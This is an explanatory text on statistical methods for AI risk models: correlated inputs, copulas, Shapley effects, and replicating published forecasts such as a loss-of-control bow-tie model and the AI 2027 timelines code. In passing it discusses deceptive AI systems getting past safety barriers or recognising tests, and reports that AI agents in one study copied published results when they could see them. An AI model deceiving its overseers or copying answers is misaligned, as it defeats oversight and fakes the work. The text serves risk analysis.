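Independent sampling can instead overstate the uncertainty when a calibration makes inputs offset each other. In the table above, the share and the fraction observed always multiply to 2.5 percent, the observed rate in the data. An analyst who sampled them independently over the same ranges could get any observed rate from 0.8 to 7.5 percent.

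### A narrow interval for loss of control

A June 2026 preprint shows how much dependence between inputs can matter. It estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, using a *bow-tie* model, which joins a fault tree for the causes of a central event to an event tree for its consequences. The fault tree has six threats, including deceptive alignment (an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals) and the failure of shutdown mechanisms. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers to get the probability of loss of control by that route, then adds the six results.

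The modellers gave every input a triangular distribution based on their reading of the literature, and drew all the inputs independently in each of 1,000 runs. The median probability of losing control is 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The preprint presents this narrow interval as a sign of consistency and of robustness under the model's assumptions.

The assumption that the inputs are independent explains the narrow interval better than the number of runs does, since more runs would locate the interval's ends more precisely without moving them apart. The published table of inputs makes this testable. The fault tree uses 23 inputs, six for the threats and 17 for the barriers. The next table shows the interval calculated under different assumptions about how the inputs vary together.

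| How the 23 inputs vary | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|
| All independently | 11.1% to 14.8% |
| Independently, but with one value per run for a barrier that appears on several routes | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| All high or all low together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The first interval is slightly wider than the published one, by more than chance in 1,000 runs would explain. The second accounts for repeats among the 17 barriers. For example, "scalable alignment techniques" appears on three routes with the same range each time. If those techniques work worse than expected against one threat, they will probably work worse against the others, but independent draws treat them as three unrelated barriers.

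The last row is an extreme case, because no one would expect the inputs to be perfectly correlated. But a correlation of only 0.2 between every pair of inputs would roughly double the interval's width. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting all six threat probabilities to their lowest values gives a risk of 8.2 percent, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9 percent. Both results are far outside the published interval, although both use only values that the modellers considered possible. Independent sampling almost never produces them because it would have to draw six extreme values in the same run.

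The interval is narrow partly because of the independence assumption and partly because of the input ranges. Each of the 17 barriers has a range of exactly ten percentage points either side of its central value, and for many of them, according to the notes, no source gives the figure directly. Even when all the inputs move together, the upper end of the interval is 23.5 percent, while the preprint cites an expert survey with estimates from 10 to 80 percent for superintelligent systems. Representing that disagreement would require much wider input ranges.

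The model also assumes that one barrier's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, which affects the central estimate more than the interval. The three barriers against deceptive alignment have failure probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 percent, so under this assumption all three fail 13.5 percent of the time. But an AI system that can deceive its way past one barrier can probably get past the others too. If the second and third each failed 80 percent of the time once the earlier ones had failed, all three would fail 38 percent of the time. Deceptive alignment would then contribute about 8 percentage points to the risk instead of about 3.

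### Sampling with a copula

A *copula* is a function that describes how inputs vary together, separately from the distribution of each input. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, explains that this separation is always possible, by a result known as Sklar's theorem. If F1 and F2 are the cumulative distributions of two inputs, there is a copula C for which the probability that the first is below x1 and the second is below x2 equals

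C(F1(x1), F2(x2)).

A modeller can therefore keep the distributions that experts have already given and choose C afterwards. With a *Gaussian copula*, which uses correlated bell curves, one run for the first two inputs of the chain works like this:

1. Draw two independent numbers from a standard bell curve, for example 1.0 and 0.5.
2. Keep the first. Replace the second with r × 1.0 + √(1 − r²) × 0.5, which is 0.93 if r is 0.5.
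3. Convert each number to the probability that a bell curve gives a lower value: 0.84 and 0.82.
4. Find the input values with those probabilities below them. For p1 this is 0.41 and for p2 it is 0.72.

Without the correlation, the same two random numbers would have given p2 a value of 0.56. The high draw for p1 raised p2, but over many runs each input still has exactly the distribution the expert gave it. The correlation between the input values cannot exceed the r of the bell curves and is usually a little lower, so the mean of the product is slightly below 0.108.

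Few experts can state a correlation directly. It is easier to ask: "If the first input turned out to be above your median, how likely is it that the second is above your median too?" With a Gaussian copula, an answer of one half means no correlation, and two thirds means a correlation of 0.5. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, though, so the expert must answer 45 questions, and the answers may be impossible to combine. For example, if p1 and p2 have a correlation of 0.9 in the bell curves, and so do p2 and p3, the correlation between p1 and p3 must be at least 0.62.

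### Why the extremes need their own assumption

Pairs of inputs with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often both are extreme together. *Tail dependence* is the chance that one input is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the cutoff for "extreme" moves to ever rarer values. The next table compares independent inputs with inputs linked by two copulas, both with r set to 0.5. The t copula replaces the bell curves with heavier-tailed curves, here with three degrees of freedom.

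| If the first input is in its | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1%, chance that the second is too | 1% | 13% | more than 31% |
| top 0.1%, chance that the second is too | 0.1% | 5% | more than 31% |

With the Gaussian copula, the chance that one input is extreme when the other is falls towards zero as the values become more extreme, while with this t copula it never falls below 31 percent. The choice of copula would matter little for the average risk, but it matters more if catastrophe is likely only when two safeguards both have failure rates in the top 1 percent of their distributions. Both rates are that high in 1 run in 10,000 with independent inputs, about 1 in 780 with the Gaussian copula and more than 1 in 320 with the t copula.

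To choose between the copulas, the modeller has to ask experts about extremes as well as medians, because answers about medians do not help with that choice. One such question is how likely the second safeguard is to be nearly useless if the first one is. Strong tail dependence is the more cautious assumption where the inputs share a cause that could defeat both safeguards completely, such as an AI system that can recognise when it is being tested.

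Perrier lists several copulas with tail dependence but uses a Gaussian copula in his toy model of a delivery business with three stages. Using AI at every stage reduced the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17 to 5 percent, but raised the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes from 50 to 63 units. That rise cannot be attributed to dependence alone, because he also gave each AI stage a small chance of a very large failure. With a t copula, large failures at different stages would coincide more often.

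### Reordering, whole respondents and common causes

Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a simpler method in 1982. The modeller samples each input separately, then reorders the values so that the ranks of the inputs have roughly the desired correlation. The next table shows this for five runs, with a target Spearman coefficient of 0.5.

| Run | p1 | Rank that p2 should have | p2 after reordering |
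|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.57 |

The mean of p1 × p2 is 0.104 in these runs, compared with an expected 0.076 if the values were paired at random. Reordering leaves the sampled values unchanged, so the method works with Latin hypercube samples and with distributions of any shape. In practice, a computer generates the ranks from a table of random scores with the right correlations. The modeller needs a rank correlation for every pair of inputs. The scores usually come from normal distributions, so extreme values coincide about as rarely as they do under a Gaussian copula.

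Using all of one randomly drawn respondent's answers in each run requires no extra questions and preserves any tendency for extreme answers to occur together. However, the simulation can only use combinations that someone in the panel gave, so a panel of five experts provides little information about how extreme values coincide. This method also leaves out dependence within one expert's uncertainty. An expert who gives wide ranges for two steps may believe that both values will be at the top of their range or both at the bottom, but drawing separately from the two ranges doesn't reflect that belief.

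A Bayesian network can include the common cause as a separate input. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be good or bad at deception. If they are good at it, p1 averages 0.3 and p2 averages 0.6. If they are bad at it, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2. Once the modeller knows which is the case, the two inputs are independent. Their overall means are still 0.2 and 0.4, but the mean of their product is (0.18 + 0.02)/2, or 0.10.

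Experts then have to answer each question once for every level of the common cause, which doubles the number of questions in this example. But people who work on AI can discuss a question like "How often would this monitor fail if AI systems were good at deception?" more easily than a correlation. Touzet and colleagues add that others can inspect a network's assumptions, though they warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate. If the diagram omits another common cause of two inputs, the network will still understate their dependence.

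When the dependence comes from calibration, the modeller can calculate one input from the others or discard draws that contradict the data. EleutherAI discarded draws for two of its inputs, the fraction of misbehaviour observed today and the fraction observed in the long run. It drew them independently and rejected any combination in which the observed fraction would currently be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. Raising the limit to 20 points had little effect on the results. The group could handle the 2.5 percent constraint by dividing a sampled value of the observed rate by the fraction observed to get each world's starting share.

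### Unstable coefficients and shares that do not add up

Dependence also makes the inputs harder to rank. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, a regression has few runs that separate their effects, a problem known as *collinearity*. If the correlation between them is r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is 3.2 when r is 0.95.

Suppose two such inputs have equal influence and a regression on 100 runs has an R² of 0.64. Each input's true standardised coefficient is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.20. One sample could easily give estimates of 0.1 and 0.7, and the next could reverse them. Their sum is much more stable, at 0.81 with a standard error of 0.06, so the analyst can measure the pair's joint influence but not how it divides between them. The squared coefficients also no longer add up to R². Their sum is 0.33, and the remaining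 0.31 comes from the inputs moving together.

With 100,000 runs, the coefficients would be stable but still hard to use. Each would measure the effect of changing one input while the other stays fixed, which rarely happens in the runs.

Sobol indices have a different problem, which is that they no longer divide the output's variance into separate shares when inputs are correlated. Suppose the output is the sum of two normally distributed inputs that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the output is 3. Learning either input removes 75 percent of it, because the value of one also gives information about the other. The two first-order indices therefore add up to 1.5, although the inputs don't interact. The total index of each input is only 0.25, because only 25 percent of the variance remains once the other input is known. Subtracting an input's first-order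 index from its total index normally gives the share due to interactions, but here it gives −0.5.

First-order indices are still a valid guide to which input is most worth learning, but they no longer divide the variance into separate parts. The ordinary pick-freeze method fails altogether, because swapping one input's values between samples breaks the dependence and creates combinations that the modeller considers very unlikely.

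### Shapley effects

*Shapley effects* divide the output's variance into shares that always add up to 1. They use a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. If an analyst learned all the inputs one at a time, an input's Shapley effect would be the share of the variance that learning it removes, averaged over all possible orders. Dependent inputs share the credit for what they have in common, because each is learned first equally often.

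With two inputs, there are only two orders. Let v1 be the share of variance removed by learning input 1 alone, and v2 the share removed by learning input 2 alone. If the analyst learns input 1 first, it gets credit for v1. If it comes second, it gets whatever is left, 1 − v2. Its Shapley effect is therefore

½ × (v1 + 1 − v2).

Suppose ln P is the sum of the logarithms of two step probabilities. The logarithms roughly follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of ln P is 4 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 1, or 7.

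| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share removed if learned first | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Share removed if learned second | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Shapley effect | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The Shapley effects add up to 1, and each one lies between the two shares it averages. The calculation gets longer with more inputs because the exact method needs the variance that each subset of inputs removes, and ten inputs have 1,024 subsets.

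An input that appears nowhere in the equations can also have a nonzero Shapley effect. Suppose the output depends only on input 1, and input 2 has a correlation of r with input 1. If both inputs follow bell curves and the output is linear, learning input 2 before input 1 removes a fraction r² of the output's variance, and learning it after input 1 removes none. Input 2's Shapley effect is the average of the two, r²/2. That is 0.125 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.95 it is 0.45, compared with 0.55 for input 1, which alone determines the output.

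Whether this is a fault depends on what the analysis is for. If input 1 is how often a safeguard fails against advanced AI, and input 2 is its failure rate in today's tests, then learning input 2 reduces uncertainty about the risk, so it makes sense to give input 2 credit when deciding what to measure. But a developer who adjusts the safeguard only to pass today's tests may not reduce the risk, so a high Shapley effect is not a reason to intervene on an input. It also does not show that the modeller has to keep the input, since removing input 2 from the example would leave every result unchanged.

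The credit also depends on which inputs the modeller lists. If the list includes a nearly perfect copy of an important input, the original and the copy each get about half the credit. With three copies, all four inputs get about a quarter each, and a less influential input could rank first. Analysts can limit this effect by grouping closely related inputs and giving each group a single score.

If the dependence has a known common cause, ranking that cause and the independent remainders may be clearer. In the earlier example of two inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, each input could be the sum of a shared part and a separate part, each with a variance of 0.5. The shared part then accounts for two thirds of the output's variance and the separate parts for one sixth each. These shares are ordinary Sobol indices because the three parts are independent. If the shared part is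 how good AI systems are at deception, the ranking is a reason to study deception rather than what is specific to either safeguard. That conclusion would not hold if the shared part were only the general optimism of whoever supplied the numbers.

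## Repeating a published risk analysis

Asking different experts the same questions shows how much a result depends on who supplied the numbers. Other ways of repeating an analysis take less effort and catch different mistakes. The table lists five, starting with the one that keeps the most of the original work.

| What the outsider does | What a different result can reveal | What the original team has to publish |
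|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code with the same seed | Missing files, hidden settings, numbers copied wrongly into the text | Code, input files, seed, software versions, raw results |
| Reruns the same code with a new seed | Too few runs | The same, plus the number of runs and the error it implies |
| Writes new code from the text | Bugs, and choices the text leaves out | Every equation, input distribution and sampling rule, including how inputs depend on each other |
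| Asks new experts and keeps the structure | Dependence on one panel | The exact questions, background material, how the team chose the experts, each expert's answers |
| Builds a new risk model of the same harm | Dependence on one structure | A precise definition of the harm, the period covered and the evidence used |

A matching result means more for checks further down the table, but a mismatch is harder to explain. If the same code and seed give a different number, the cause must be in the files or the software, whereas if a new team with its own model structure gets ten times the risk, the cause could be almost anything. The new team should avoid looking at the original estimates until it has finished, because they could influence its own.

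Ozer and colleagues make the first three repetitions possible for their model of containment failure. They print the seed (260903), the input distributions and all five equations, and link to the code and the results of individual runs. The text gives enough detail to check the main results by hand. With weak controls and every input at its mean, the equations give an incident rate of 2.1 percent. An approximate correction for the spread of the inputs raises this to about 2.5 percent, and the published figure is 2.498 percent. The same calculation for strong controls gives about 0.30 percent, compared with a published 0.301 percent. This match is good evidence that the code does what the text describes, but it can't show whether the weights are right, because any rewrite of the code would use the same weights.

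### Nine people and one AI model

Murray and colleagues collected two sets of estimates for their risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached supplied one set and revised it after a discussion. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the other set by simulating five specialists, answering once for each, without discussion.

For the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack, the AI estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The gap was much larger for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where the AI estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so these gaps compound. If attackers, attempts and damage were each 54 percent lower, total risk would be about a tenth as high. The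 experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the AI estimates did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

Nobody knows which set is closer to the truth. The procedures also differed, so some of the gap may come from discussion and revision rather than the estimators. The team still used only AI estimates for its other eight scenarios, with one human expert checking them for implausible values. It acknowledges that the resulting totals may be too low.

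Both sets contained odd answers. For some inputs, the AI model estimated a smaller effect for a more capable system than for a less capable one, even though its instructions stated that the more capable system could also do all the easier tasks. One human expert, apparently overlooking the baseline without AI, gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same number at every level of capability. Publishing only an average would hide all of these, which is a reason to publish each estimator's answers.

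The five invented specialists also agreed with each other more than the nine people did. This could easily be mistaken for confidence. If n estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, five estimates are worth 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.25. The correlation here is invented, and the spread of the answers doesn't reveal the real one, because an error that all five share doesn't make them differ. But all five come from the same training, so a high correlation is likely. Asking the model again would mostly measure the randomness in how it generates text. Models from different developers would be somewhat better, though they learn from much of the same material.

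Repeating an analysis that used AI estimators also requires the prompts and the exact model version, which the developer may withdraw. If the original analysts save every answer, outsiders can still repeat the rest of the calculation.

### The AI 2027 timelines code

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems become superintelligent in 2027 and, in one ending, kill everyone. A supporting document forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do the work of its best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The document forecasts AI progress, not catastrophe, but risk estimates use such forecasts. Gan's simulation of an AI laboratory, for instance, relies on the same group's judgments.

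In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long examination of the forecast and its roughly 300 lines of code. As titotal (2025) explains in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the simpler of its two methods extrapolates the *time horizon* of AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, here 80 percent. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. In a little under half of the runs, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

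4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 250 hours (about six weeks of work), roughly the level one of the two main forecasters required for a superhuman coder. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up AI research.

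| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user reran the actual code with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that this test changes one input and wrongly leaves another alone. If doublings speed up as AI systems improve, a much weaker system should have a much longer doubling time. Following the same curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and starting there delays the result by about 160 years instead of 15 months. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test because the two inputs depend on each other, but it doesn't show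 that the curve is the right one.

The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the historical data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data, and defends its choice mainly on conceptual grounds, for example that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

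The code also kept the 10 percent fixed in every run. A sensitivity analysis of the sampled inputs would therefore have shown no influence from it, although titotal considers it one of the most influential numbers in the model. In the example that starts at 15 minutes, changing it to 5 percent raises the result from 29 months to 36, and changing it to 15 percent lowers the result to 24. A revised version of the model samples this percentage.

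Some of the problems were differences between the text and the code. The forecasters' preferred method starts from the date when AI systems will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the code used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, one of which ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table in the write-up. Someone writing new code from the text might well have used the fitted curve, got different dates and so discovered the problem.

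titotal found the most consequential error by running the model backward. It implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. The AI Futures Project traced this largely to a bug in how the code increased the speedup over time, and calculated that fixing it would delay the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the group's own, the median for one forecaster's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

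The group paid both critics $500 but still rejects most of titotal's objections. It argues that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. It also argues that 2027 remained a serious possibility, which the revised figures support. But a shift of more than two years matters to anyone who used the original median as an input, and the forecast had already reached a large audience.

Rerunning the code would not have exposed the bug, because the same code repeats the same mistake with any seed. Changing inputs does not always help either. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier outside run in which the probability of accelerating growth was set to about zero because it looked suspicious, but many of the problems that titotal later found were missed. titotal went further by turning the verbal description into equations and testing them outside the forecast period. titotal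 also suspected that the code took its starting date from the computer's clock, in which case even an exact rerun could give a different answer on another day.

### Inputs that change after publication

The time horizons come from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and METR has since revised them. In January 2026, it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the tasks now take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described the correction of a mistake in regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that limits extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons at 50 percent reliability by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier models.

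A 20 percent cut can noticeably delay a forecast for a quantity that doubles every few months, because it lowers recent values more than old ones and so reduces the estimated growth rate. Suppose an analyst sees the horizon rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every 4 months. Ten more doublings would take another 40 months. If the correction lowers the latest value to 12.8 hours and leaves the first unchanged, the doubling time becomes 4.35 months and reaching the same level takes 45 months. About 1.3 months of that five-month delay comes from the lower starting point, and the rest comes from slower growth.

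An outsider who repeats an older analysis with today's METR figures could therefore get a different answer and wrongly suspect the code. To prevent this, the analysis should give the value it used, the version of the task set, the reliability level and the download date. Small slips are also easy to make, as when the AI 2027 website showed one AI model with a horizon of 30 minutes when METR's figure was 15.

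An input with a version number can still be inaccurate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that different conventions for measuring human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, at least as much as the March correction did. A risk model should therefore sample the horizon from a range even when its source is well documented.

### Rewriting the code with AI agents

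Writing new code from a published description takes a lot of work, so few people do it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether AI agents could do it for 48 papers in economics and political science. An AI model first extracted each paper's methods and made copies of its tables with the numbers removed. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a program to fill in each table. The agent had no access to the paper, its results or its code, because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them.

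For the three best agents, 85 to 91 percent of the regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals. For the best agent, more than 80 percent were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the remaining differences to papers that did not describe their methods fully, and fewer to agents that misread or ignored the description.

This suggests that a first check of a risk model could take little work. The original programs in the study averaged about 5,600 lines, while the AI 2027 timelines code has about 300, and risk models often need no data beyond their inputs. If an agent's version gives a different answer, the list of differences would show the original team which steps its text leaves out, even if the agent also made mistakes.

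However, people had already confirmed that the original code for all 48 papers reproduced the published results, so the study doesn't show how well agents detect errors in unchecked work. Its measures of success, matching a coefficient's sign and landing within two standard errors, are also too lenient for a risk model. Probabilities are never negative, so their signs always match, and an agent using the same data should get almost exactly the same coefficients. A better test for a Monte Carlo risk model is whether the original and reproduced results differ by more than chance would explain, given the number of runs. Several copies of one agent may also fill a gap in the text with the same wrong guess, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

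By repeating a published risk analysis, agents can check only its calculation. An agent that perfectly reproduced the AI 2027 forecast would also have reproduced its fixed 10 percent.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Full publication can be dangerous when a risk model describes deliberate misuse. A detailed model of an attack lists its steps and the probability that each succeeds, and an attacker could use an influence ranking to see which step most needs work. But Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They published a full example of their ransomware model, whose steps come from a public catalogue of attack methods. The same openness would be harder to defend for a biological weapon, because knowing the most difficult step might help an attacker.

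Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure", in which different readers see different amounts of detail. They also call for independent evaluation and institutions that keep risk models up to date. Disclosure could, for example, have three tiers.

| Who sees it | What they see | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Code, seed, equations and input distributions, with neutral names such as "step 4" | Reruns and rewrites of the code |
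| Vetted reviewers | The real names of the steps, the sources and the experts' reasons | The estimates, with new experts |
| A regulator or independent evaluator | Confidential test results and incident reports from developers | The whole analysis, with a new structure |

Giving the steps neutral names hides the dangerous details and still lets anyone check the arithmetic. But a public reader could not judge whether 30 percent is a sensible probability for "step 4". The cybersecurity expert who caught three altered values in Murray and colleagues' baseline was able to because he knew what each step involved. The numbers may also reveal sensitive information if a knowledgeable reader can guess the steps from their order. And if the developer picks the vetted reviewers, outsiders have less reason to trust their verdict.

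Jackson and colleagues list tracking assumptions as a separate open problem. They also describe an existing framework for AI risk assessment that asks assessors to document their assumptions and uncertainty alongside each estimate. For a quantitative risk model, such a record could look like the following example, which uses two assumptions from the AI 2027 forecast.

| Assumption | Basis | Treatment in the runs | When to review it |
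|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon starts at 15 minutes | METR's 2025 measurements at 80 percent reliability | Fixed | When METR revises its figures |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | The forecasters' judgment | Fixed | When new horizons depart from the curve |

A reader of this table would see that neither number varies between runs and that the 10 percent is based on judgment. The team could also use the record to identify which results to recalculate when METR issues a correction. The team can publish the record even if some of the values are private, because a reader can learn that an assumption is two years old and comes from a single expert without learning the number.
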